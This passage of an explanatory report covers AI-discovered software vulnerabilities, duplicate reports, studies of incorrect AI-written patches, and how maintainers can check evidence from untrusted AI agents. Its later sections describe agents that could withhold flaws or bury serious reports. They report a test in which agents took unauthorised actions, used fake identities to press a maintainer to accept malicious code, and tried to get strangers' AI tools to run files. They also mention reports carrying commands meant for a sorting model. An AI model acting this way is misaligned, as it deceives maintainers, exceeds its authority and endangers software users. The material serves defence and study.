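Better tools could make the problem of duplicate reports worse. If 20 researchers each run a tool that independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.9% (1 − 0.7²⁰), and the list receives six reports of it on average. If the tool's chance rises to 90%, the list receives 18 reports on average, but the flaw is hardly more likely to be found.

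Some of the duplicates on the Linux list concerned flaws that developers had already fixed. Researchers could avoid these by running their PoC on the newest kernel before reporting. But if a flaw is known and not yet fixed, the newest kernel still crashes, and researchers can't see earlier reports of it on a private list. Public reports like curl's would let researchers check first, though attackers could read the reports too.

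curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. They rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. When the month ended, he knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be certain. During the pause, researchers could still find the same flaws but could not report them to the project.

### Requiring a proof of concept or a patch

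A project can require a PoC and run it automatically before anyone reads the report. That check would have caught the fake HTTP/3 exploit, but it would do little about the reports curl receives now. Stenberg says AI-assisted reports often come with good PoCs, which used to take reporters a lot of work and now take "a prompt or two". All 45 reports from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, and the maintainers still had to decide that 40 of them did not describe vulnerabilities.

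A strict rule could also keep out real vulnerabilities. Of the 81 that curl confirmed in 2026, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Most of the other 67 presumably cause no error that AddressSanitizer could detect. One flaw in curl's *vuln 8.16.0*, a list of published vulnerabilities, makes libcurl send login data meant for one site to another. A PoC for it needs two servers and a check that the second one received the data, so a rule that accepted only crashes would exclude the report.

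Patches can save the maintainers more work if they are correct. In February, Stenberg said the patches AI tools proposed were never good. In November, he found that some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, someone still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The patch in the one completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

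People attached fixes to bug reports before the current wave of AI findings. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* describes a team that sent 168 bug reports to open-source projects between August and November 2023, some with fixes. Maintainers had accepted about 45% of the reports by the time it was written. They valued the fixes, but the figure does not show whether reports with fixes were accepted more often than those without.

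### Shared clearing houses

A clearing house collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates and helps to produce a fix. At least five such projects or coalitions started within about two months in 2026. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, lets selected business customers submit flaws in the exact software version they use. Red Hat's engineers then write a patch for that version and coordinate it with the original project. In Athena, led by Chainguard, members pool the flaws they find and receive repaired versions before the flaws become public. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to serve maintainers and also to collect findings from the other initiatives.

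A clearing house handles duplicates better than a proof-of-concept requirement does, because someone there can compare private reports that the researchers can't see. But if two researchers send the same flaw to different clearing houses, the maintainer may still hear about it twice unless the clearing houses share their lists.

Athena's model also protects members while everyone else still runs the vulnerable version. That may be acceptable for a short time if the members pay for repairs that would not otherwise happen. Chainguard said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, but this does not mean that maintainers had confirmed or fixed them.

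### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have tested a more laborious approach, in which the finder does most of the triage. They used MDASH, the Microsoft system that scored highly on CyberGym.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes how MDASH first maps the code and the places where untrusted data can enter. Specialised agents then look for possible flaws, other agents judge whether each one is real and reachable, and a final stage tries to write a proof of concept (PoC). On CyberGym, the system failed on 52 of the 1,507 tasks. It did not identify the intended flaw in 8, found the flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm in 10, and could not produce a working PoC in 34. Some inputs crashed Microsoft's own build of the program but not the benchmark's.

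Microsoft's score of 96.5% counts any crash, including those caused by a flaw other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues designed a stricter before-and-after comparison, so Microsoft's score should not be compared with results that had to pass that test.

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that in the pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. According to 商傳媒, GitHub's security researchers removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a proposed fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

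By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had been released. They had therefore accepted at least 56% of the reports. The other 44 may include flaws they had accepted but not yet fixed, as well as reports they had rejected or not examined.

Only 12.4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November had a known patch. But the pilot involved six projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, many of which may have had no such support, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the human checks. An ImageMagick maintainer said the checks helped. Understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on the fix could begin, and the checked reports made this process much more efficient.

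The human checks took about two days per project, or 12 days in all. That comes to about an hour per report if it covers the whole team's work, or almost seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on each project. If the team spent only 12 days in total, it can't have examined thousands of findings closely, so software must have discarded most of them. Some of the discarded findings may have been real, like the ten flaws that MDASH wrongly dismissed on CyberGym.

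## AI-written patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Busy maintainers often prefer a patch to another report, and AI systems can now write patches for a few dollars each. The quickest way to check a patch is to rerun the crashing input on the patched program. In several studies from 2026, researchers read the patches that passed this check or tested them more strictly, and found that between a third and a half were wrong. Many of the wrong patches had also passed the project's existing tests.

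### Three ways to stop the same crash

The toy program `parse_record` copies up to 255 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, and the file `record32.bin` makes it crash. Each of these lines is a separate patch, which a developer could insert just above the call to `malloc`:

```c
if (len == 32) return -1;   // the length-32 patch
if (len > 16) len = 16;     // the truncating patch
if (len > 16) return -1;    // the rejecting patch
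```

Each of the three patches stops `record32.bin` from causing a crash. Testing a second crashing input, such as a 17-byte record, is enough to show that the length-32 patch is wrong.

No crashing input will expose the truncating patch, because the copy now always stops in time. But if the records are account names, the patch shortens the 17-character name `backup-operators2` to `backup-operators`, which may be a different account. If it is, the program continues with the wrong account and reports no error.

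A test can catch both wrong patches if it checks what the function returns as well as whether it crashes. The test would give the function a 17-byte record and require it to return −1. The truncating patch fails because it shortens the record and processes it instead of returning −1, and the length-32 patch fails because it crashes.

Somebody first has to decide that −1 is the right result. If the records were captions for a small display, users might prefer a shortened caption to none. The truncating patch even meets both conditions that a patch had to satisfy in the earlier formula. No input triggers the overflow, and every record that used to work still gives the same result. A full definition needs a third condition, for the inputs that the old program mishandled:

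∀x ∈ X∖L : P′(x) ∈ A(x)

L is the set of legitimate inputs that the old program handled correctly, and X∖L is the set of all other inputs. A(x) is the set of results the maintainers would accept for the input x. When a record is too long, A(x) contains only −1 for account names, but for captions it might contain the result for the shortened text.

### What two reviewers found in the AI Cyber Challenge

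Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in patches for the 63 flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge. They gave two agents the true PoV and the sanitizer's report for each flaw. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent that was one of several Team Atlanta had used. Each agent tried each flaw three times, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

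Automatic checks built each patched program, reran the PoV and ran the project's functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%) to be wrong.

These figures seem to count flaws rather than individual patches, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the numbers of flaws the two agents repaired. If so, a flaw counted as repaired when at least one of three runs produced a correct patch, and the share of wrong patches among all those that passed may have been higher.

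Generating the patches cost $119.53 with Claude Code and $221.69 with MultiRetrieval, while the manual check took two person-weeks, or 80 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the check would cost $8,000, more than 20 times the combined cost of generating the patches.

Zhang and colleagues sort the errors into five kinds. Some patches treated the symptom but not the cause. For example, several flaws made a program loop forever, and agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing what kept the loop going. A large but harmless document might then reach the limit too.

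Other repairs were incomplete. The photo-metadata library libexif kept a pointer to memory it had already released. An agent cleared the pointer where one function used it, but the mistake was in the memory function, so other code that called the memory function could still trigger the bug.

Some patches removed the crash but changed what the program did. One patch for the image library libavif produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The library calculates each pixel's colour partly from its neighbours. The patch mishandled this calculation, and the functional tests did not cover it.

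A patch can also introduce a new bug. In systemd, an agent caused a memory leak by deleting a call that releases memory. The toy program would also leak memory if the rejecting patch were one line lower, below `malloc`, losing 16 bytes for every record it rejected.

The remaining errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. A network packet often includes a field for its own length, which an attacker can falsify. In Wireshark, agents confused this value with a length the program had already verified.

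### The teams' accuracy

The competing systems submitted patches too, and the organisers' scoring gives an accuracy for each team. Duplicates don't count in these figures. The numbers of accurate patches follow from the published rates:

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
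| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into either end of the table. They attribute Shellphish's perfect score to strict filtering, which included five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, and to the particular challenges it patched. The score is also based on only 11 patches. A system that was right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹).

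Theori and Fuzzing Brain scored low mostly because of bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor handling of duplicates was the cause, which would mean the fault was in the software around the model.

The more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have a model reconsider its own work. Even so, wrong patches remained common. The teams' rates are hard to compare with those from the manual review, because the organisers scored patches partly by testing them against every team's PoVs, while the manual review relied on a reviewer reading the code.

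### Retesting patches with the developers' own tests

When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test of how the program should now behave. Researchers can hide this test from an AI system, let it write a patch, and then run the test as a stricter check. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* for 209 flaws from 20 projects, a set they call PVBench. They tried three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, models from spring 2025, and made five attempts per flaw with each combination.

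Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the tests that existed before the fix. Of these patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate was between 32.3% and 49.8% for every combination of system and model.

In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` produces a list of numbers or characters. The call `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text, crashed the unpatched version. An AI patch made PHP stop with an error unless both values were text. But PHP allows such mixtures on purpose, and the developers' test requires this call to return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. Both the AI patch and the developers' patch passed PHP's older tests.

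A patch that rejects the dangerous input is wrong here, although rejecting is the right fix for account names in the toy program. The missing rule is in PHP's documentation.

A patch can fail one of these tests and still be safe, because some tests check for an exact error message. For instance, a test for the XML library libxml2 checks for a particular sentence about a circular definition, so a safe patch with different wording would fail. The 42.3% therefore measures how often a patch differed from what the developers intended, and probably includes some harmless differences.

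Some wrong patches also passed the tests. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed and compared them with the developers' versions. About 74% were equivalent, and most of the rest were slower or clumsier. The researchers considered the other 172 (10.1%) incorrect because they got around a check in an improvised way. Including the 1,250 patches that failed the tests, 1,422 of the 2,952 patches were incorrect by their count, or 48.2%.

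Generating another patch often did not help. For 59 of the 209 flaws, every patch that passed the first checks failed the developers' tests, and for another 65, every such patch passed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the flaw itself. Similar patches from several attempts are therefore weak evidence that the fix is correct.

### When the mistake is far from the crash

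Agents tend to change the code where the sanitizer stopped the program. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, which had grown to 300 tasks. Its patches passed the original checks in 97.3% of the tasks, but 81% of the patches changed a function in the list of calls that led to the crash. In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their repair outside that list, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on it.

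A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how such a patch goes wrong. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions and runs them on a virtual machine. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, but it sometimes failed to do so because of a wrong constant. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read outside the permitted memory.

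The developers corrected the constant in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls through other functions still read outside the permitted memory. If the first argument was an array, the new check passed, and the program used that array's contents as its full list of arguments. It then calculated a wrong answer without crashing.

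Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 tasks of this type, where the correct fix lies outside the functions on the crash list. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and changed the surrounding lines, because agents may remember the original fix. In their earlier tests on SEC-bench, about 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

PatchBench tested 11 agents, including the top three from the AI Cyber Challenge. The three agents that did best on PatchBench stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the tasks. Their rates fell to 75–82% when the patches also had to handle other crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to give the right results on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

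PatchBench leaves out easy repairs by design, so its results don't represent the average flaw. In SEC-bench, the repair was somewhere other than where the program crashed in only about a third of the tasks. But a maintainer who has only the sanitizer's report can't tell in advance whether this will be true of a new flaw.

### Newer models stop more crashes

The studies give these shares of wrong patches among those that had passed the simpler checks:

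| Study | Models or agents | Stricter check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Manual review | 38% and 46% |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Developers' new tests | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues | 11 agents | More crashing inputs and comparison of results | About 45% on average |
| Northwestern University | Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers' new tests | About 33% |

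The last row comes from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), which used 112 flaws from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The study also compared three generations of Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). The newest model's patches stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only about 61%.

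The lower figure for Opus 4.7 could mean the error rate has fallen a little since 2025, but each study used different flaws and checks. The comparison of three generations of Claude is better evidence because all three worked on the same flaws. Le and colleagues found that newer models did only marginally better on the developers' tests.

Models have become far better at writing patches that stop crashes. In 2025, the agent framework OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped the crash for 34% of the flaws in SEC-bench, compared with 97.3% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Current agents produce more correct patches than older ones because they produce more patches that pass. The chance that a patch is wrong even though it passed a rerun seems to have changed much less.

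Even these measurements depend on the set-up. Le and colleagues found that telling the agent how to build and test the project raised by about 20 percentage points the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped. Some agents found the answer instead of working it out. One that could search the web downloaded the developers' fix within its first four actions. Mistakes in the set-up could also lower a score. In one case, a correct patch counted as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file.

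The studies also do not compare the AI's error rate with that of human developers, so it is hard to know how much of the problem is specific to AI. Shen and colleagues found that some of the developers' own security patches had not removed the cause of the flaw either.

The worst results come from a study of deliberately difficult cases. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex CVEs. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that only 26% of the 6,080 patches fully fixed the vulnerability without side effects. Another 49.3% left an attacker at least one way in, and 20.1% fixed the vulnerability but changed how the program behaved.

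The 26% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers sometimes deliberately gave the models misleading information. The success rate was 65% with good guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and have released their own tool for testing AI patches. Their results still suggest that the success of an AI patch depends heavily on whether someone has already understood the flaw correctly.

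### CodeMender and other patching services

Google's patching agent, CodeMender, combines several checks with human review. According to The Hacker News (2025), CodeMender's developers said in October 2025 that they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Some of the projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. At that time, researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

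Maintainers accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many patches the reviewers threw out first and how many the maintainers rejected.

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the agent receives the crash details and the code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program builds, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ projects. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

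The automatic checks are much like those that passed wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge study, so it matters that Google's engineers also review each proposed patch. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the test phase. If Google drops it before the automatic checks improve, the maintainers will have to find the remaining errors. The announcement gives no acceptance rate.

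Google also offers CodeMender to businesses. In that version, a second model judges whether the patch breaks anything else, and a person at the company has to approve every change, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026).

Other companies' figures have similar gaps. Wolf and Cochran report that maintainers fixed 55 of the 99 flaws in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, but this total doesn't show how many of the proposed fixes the maintainers used unchanged. Anthropic reports that Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, but the count doesn't show how many of the patches were correct. OpenAI started a similar initiative, Project Daybreak, in June 2026, and there seem to be no public acceptance figures for it yet.

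### What better checks can establish

The toy patches show how much the available checks differ:

| Check | Length-32 patch | Truncating patch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More crashing inputs | Catches it | Misses it | Finding the inputs |
| Fuzzing the patched program | Catches it | Misses it | Computing time |
| Comparing old and new results on valid records | Misses it | Misses it | Collecting valid inputs and judging the differences |
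| A second model as judge | Probably catches it | Depends on whether the model knows the format | Model fees |
| A proof that every write stays inside the buffer | Catches it | Misses it | Writing down the conditions |
| A test that a 17-byte record returns −1 | Catches it | Catches it | Deciding what should happen |

#### More crashing inputs and more fuzzing

Testing a patch on more crashing inputs shows whether it covers more than the one file in the report. In PatchBench, roughly a fifth of the best agents' patches that had passed the first rerun failed on these extra inputs. Once a project has the inputs, running them takes little time, but the developer has to rebuild the program for each new patch. Building Wireshark took most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for a flaw, and the system failed to patch one flaw that MultiRetrieval could repair without this limit.

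Testing for intermittent crashes requires repeated runs. Le and colleagues ran each proof of concept ten times, which is too few to rule out a rare crash.

Fuzzing after the patch can turn up crashing inputs that nobody has collected. How much a quiet period proves depends on how quickly the fuzzer would have found the remaining flaw. Suppose that it would find a crashing input once an hour on average, at random times. The probability of finding nothing in t hours is then

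e⁻ᵗ.

Five minutes of fuzzing, as in Shellphish's system, would miss the flaw 92% of the time. The fuzzer would have to run for about 4.6 hours to reduce that to 1%. Five minutes is enough to expose the length-32 patch, but a five-minute run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a patch has fixed a flaw that fuzzers took years to find.

*P2Patch* (2026) describes a more targeted search. After writing a patch, the system attacks the patched program, looking for other inputs that trigger the same flaw. Each input it confirms becomes a permanent test that later versions of the patch must pass. This search could find the unprotected functions in mruby faster than random changes to a file would. It still can't prove that no such input remains, and it requires deciding whether a new crash comes from the same flaw.

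#### Comparing old and new behaviour

A developer can look for unwanted changes by running the old and the patched program on the same harmless files and comparing the results. This would reveal the wrong colours in libavif if one of the files was a suitable picture. Rerunning a crashing input can't show whether the patch has preserved the program's behaviour on those files.

The comparison takes more work than a rerun because someone has to collect realistic files and examine the differences. Some differences are intended, and others come from harmless details such as the time of day. The comparison also can't show whether a patch is correct for inputs that the old program mishandled, such as `range(9.9, '0')`. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each patch with a repair they had checked by hand, but a maintainer fixing a newly discovered flaw has no such repair.

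Many projects also lack good tests. *From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a study of how developers fix bugs in operating-system kernels, warns that repair systems for ordinary programs usually rely on a test suite, but a kernel may not have one. A quarter of the fixed bugs in the study had no program that reproduced them.

#### A second model as judge

A model that reads the patch can consider things that no test covers, such as a comment saying that long names are invalid. It also takes far less time than an engineer would. CodeMender uses a model to judge whether a changed function still does the same job, and if the model finds a problem, the agent revises the patch.

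However, the verdict is only an opinion, and the AI Cyber Challenge results don't show that it is reliable. Team Atlanta, Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain all used models as judges, and their accuracy was 83.8%, 100% and 23.3%, respectively. Fuzzing Brain used the judge only for patches without a PoV, so its low score doesn't prove that judging failed, but the three results show that using a judge doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

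The benefit of having a second model judge patches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Suppose 40% of patches are wrong and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it rejects 80% of the wrong ones, the share of wrong patches among those it accepts falls to about 13%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first model and rejects only 30%, the share is still about 34%. These estimates assume that neither model is trying to get a harmful patch accepted.

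#### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input. The survey *Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) describes ExtractFix, a system that uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For the toy program, the solver would look for a length and a position at which the copy leaves the buffer:

16 ≤ i < len

It immediately finds a solution for the length-32 patch, at `len` = 17 and `i` = 16. No solution exists for the rejecting patch, so that patch makes the copy safe for every file.

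The same proof succeeds for the truncating patch, which also keeps `len` at 16 or below. To catch the error, someone would have to add the condition that the function returns −1 for any longer record. A proof checks only the conditions someone has written, and these are much harder to write for a large program. *From Finding to Deployment* argues that repair systems could use kernel developers' rules about locks and shared memory only if the rules were in a form that software can check.

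Some systems rerun a static-analysis tool on the patched code instead. This is easier than a full proof, but it shows only that the tool no longer reports the problem, which may still be there undetected.

#### Reading the patch

Expert review can catch every kind of error that Zhang and colleagues describe, because a person can work out why the program failed and what its users expect. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such review as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of flaws now waiting for repair. Reviewing would be easier if each patch came with a test of the intended behaviour, like the one that requires −1 for a 17-byte record. A maintainer who knows the format could check that one line faster than the whole patch, and later developers could rerun the test whenever they change the code.

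## Rerunning evidence from an AI that is not trusted

The wrong patches in the repair studies were presumably mistakes, but an AI agent could also send a finding to get someone to run a malicious program or accept a harmful change. Its operator may want this, or the agent may be pursuing its task in a way nobody authorised. Rerunning such a finding is still useful, but only if the agent controls nothing except the input.

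### A checking procedure

Suppose that an unknown agent reports the flaw in `parse_record` and sends the file `record32.bin`, a harness, a script that runs everything, and a patch. A cautious maintainer could proceed as follows:

1. Download the source code of the named version from the project's own repository, without using any link in the report.
2. Build it with a compiler and sanitizer from their usual suppliers, using the project's own harness or writing a new one.
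3. Read any supplied script before running it. Often the script only shows which options to use, and the maintainer can type the command by hand.
4. Disconnect a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the maintainer can delete afterwards) from the network, remove any passwords, keys and shared folders, and copy the program and the input into it.
5. Run the input on the affected version. Then run a harmless input on the same version, and the suspicious input on a fixed version if one exists.
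6. Before an important decision, ask another organisation to repeat the test.

Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, express the comparison in step 5 as

D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F

V means that the suspicious input triggers the flaw in the affected version. N means that a harmless input gives the same signal, and F means that the fixed version also gives it. For the toy program, a five-byte record would serve as the harmless input. If that record also crashes the program, the harness or the build is probably broken.

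A bad harness can still pass all three tests, as the faulty one for `last_char` would. A maintainer should therefore use the project's own harness or read the supplied one as carefully as they would read a patch.

Syed and Khan built a prototype that permits a disclosure step only if its evidence and approvals meet a set of rules. It rejected all 650 invalid cases they wrote to test it. Without the comparisons in step 5 it accepted 75, and without the requirement that the testers come from different organisations it accepted 50. The test shows that each rule blocks some invalid cases, but not how often real reports would break the rules, because the cases were invented.

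The prototype also treats the text of a report as data and never as instructions. This matters for maintainers who use a language model to sort their reports, because a report can contain commands meant for the model. A model that reads strangers' reports should not be able to accept patches or publish anything.

### Why an input is safer than a program

A program can do anything the person running it is allowed to do, such as read private keys or contact a server, whereas an input file can act only through the program under test.

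| Supplied item | What it could do | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Input file | Whatever the flaw in the tested program allows | Run it in isolation |
| Script that creates the input | Anything a program can do | Run it in isolation and keep only the file |
| Harness | The same, and crash a sound library | Use the project's own harness |
| Container with everything installed | The same, and hold an altered program or sanitizer | Build from the official source |
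| Patch | Harm every user after the next release | Write the repair independently |

An input file still carries some risk because it may exploit a memory error to take control of the tested program, and AddressSanitizer does not catch every bad write. The input therefore belongs in the virtual machine too.

Stronger evidence often requires a program. A PoC for the Linux kernel is usually a program, as in the K-REPRO experiments. *Antiproof* (2026) describes "proofs of exploitability", which demonstrate a complete attack on a realistic copy of a deployed system, for example by running code or bypassing a login. Such a proof is much better evidence of severity than a sanitizer error, but it may combine several vulnerabilities, and the maintainer has to run more of the finder's code to check it.

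Incomplete reports also give maintainers a reason to run the finder's code. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), a study of 470,921 public PoCs from 13 platforms, found that their reports typically lacked about 30% of what a reader needs to understand and reproduce the flaw. A maintainer who can't work out the set-up may welcome a ready-made container, like the Docker image that came with curl's most serious recent report. A maintainer who doesn't trust the finder can read the container's build instructions and follow them with the official source code.

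### Malicious code in public PoCs

Attackers have published fake PoCs to target the people who test them. Lee and colleagues mention hundreds of malicious or fake examples, so the danger is real, but it is hard to say how common such PoCs are.

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) examined a sample of 200 GitHub repositories connected with CVEs, from 2018 to 2026. Two contained only a mistyped CVE number. Of the other 198, seven (3.5%) had disappeared by the time of review, five of them together with their owners' accounts, possibly because of malicious code. That percentage is a poor estimate of the share of malicious PoCs, because some repositories may have disappeared for other reasons and some malicious ones may still be online. The paper also mentions repositories whose code is compiled or deliberately hard to read, sometimes with malware inside. A maintainer can't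 carry out step 3 on such code, so it is reasonable to refuse it.

A label such as "for educational purposes only" gives little assurance that code is safe to run. In *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024), ChatGPT classified about 35,200 GitHub repositories that claimed an educational purpose and marked 9,294 of them (26%) as malicious. It judged the repositories by their descriptions, and those it marked malicious included ransomware and other tools for attacking third parties, so the 26% doesn't show how many would harm the person who downloads them.

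AI agents have also tried to get people to run malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that sent files to strangers during a test and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run the contents.

### What still has to be trusted

Even a maintainer who follows every step relies on several things:

- the project's repository, which must hold the genuine source code
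- the compiler and the sanitizer
- the software that isolates the test from the rest of the computer
- the maintainer's own judgement about the harness

The finder supplies none of these, but they can still have flaws. Anthropic's public list of CVEs found by its models includes two in isolation software. A flaw in runc, which starts containers, lets a container image write to files on the computer that runs it. A flaw in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, lets a virtual machine reach outside its permitted memory on the host computer. An agent that can find such flaws might also use them, so a separate computer with nothing valuable on it is safer than a virtual machine on a maintainer's laptop.

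### Omissions, rankings and volume

Rerunning can test only the flaws that an AI reports to the maintainer, so it cannot show whether the AI found others and withheld them. An AI could keep the most dangerous flaw for its operator even if every flaw it reported was reproducible.

An organisation that hires an AI to search its code can test for omissions by planting flaws, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did. If the AI finds all m planted flaws but withholds each with probability q, it reports all of them with probability

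(1 − q)ᵐ.

For q = 0.1 and m = 20, this is about 12%, so the test would reveal at least one omission about 88% of the time. But a missing report may only mean that the AI overlooked the flaw. An AI that recognises the planted flaws could also report all of them and withhold only real ones. Searching the same code with an unrelated AI system may find some of the flaws that the first one withheld.

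The agent also controls the order and number of the reports it sends. Suppose a maintainer can assess five reports a day and the agent sends 100, with the only serious one at the bottom. The maintainer reaches it on the twentieth day. Reading the reports in random order reduces the average to 10.5 days and prevents the agent from controlling the order in which they are read. Limiting the agent to ten reports would save more time, but it could then leave out the serious one.

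### What else a patch does

An agent could send a genuine crashing input with a patch that repairs the flaw and also adds something harmful. The old version would crash on the input and the patched one would not, so rerunning it would not reveal the harmful addition. Confirming the flaw may also make the maintainer less suspicious of the patch. The safest response is to accept the input and write the repair independently. If the maintainer uses the patch, every changed line needs a reason. The repair to the toy program needs only one new line, so any others would stand out.

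The AISI incident shows that agents may try to get harmful changes accepted. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

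In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about the code. AISI reports that a member of the public, presumably the same person, had opened the code in an isolated environment.

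AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside a test, or how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

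The defence worked without anyone needing to answer those questions. Reading the change and opening it in isolation would have exposed a human attacker's code too. But AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Maintainers who now receive reports faster than they can read them can't easily be that vigilant.

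### Publishing a hash now and the evidence later

A PoC that convinces a maintainer also helps an attacker, so finders usually show it to very few people before a fix exists. Until then, everyone else has to trust the finding, even though it would be easy to check with the PoC. The finder can partly address this by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the evidence.

Anthropic uses the hash function SHA-3-512, whose codes are 512 bits long. In practice, nobody can find a different text with the same code or work back from the code to a long, unpredictable text. For a report m, the finder publishes

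h = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number. Without r, an attacker could guess a short report. If the report only named one of 20 types of flaw and one of 10,000 lines, there would be 200,000 possibilities, and a computer could hash them all in about a second. After the fix, the finder publishes r and m, and anyone can calculate the hash again and compare.

A match proves that the finder had this exact text by the time the hash became public. To confirm that the flaw is real, somebody still has to rerun the PoC once it is public.

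Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date of an independently saved copy of the ledger.

A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of thousands of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder to hide, because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and is visibly marked. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and date. The severity ratings appear once Anthropic has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. But the ledger doesn't show flaws that Anthropic never entered.

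### Proving that a crashing input exists

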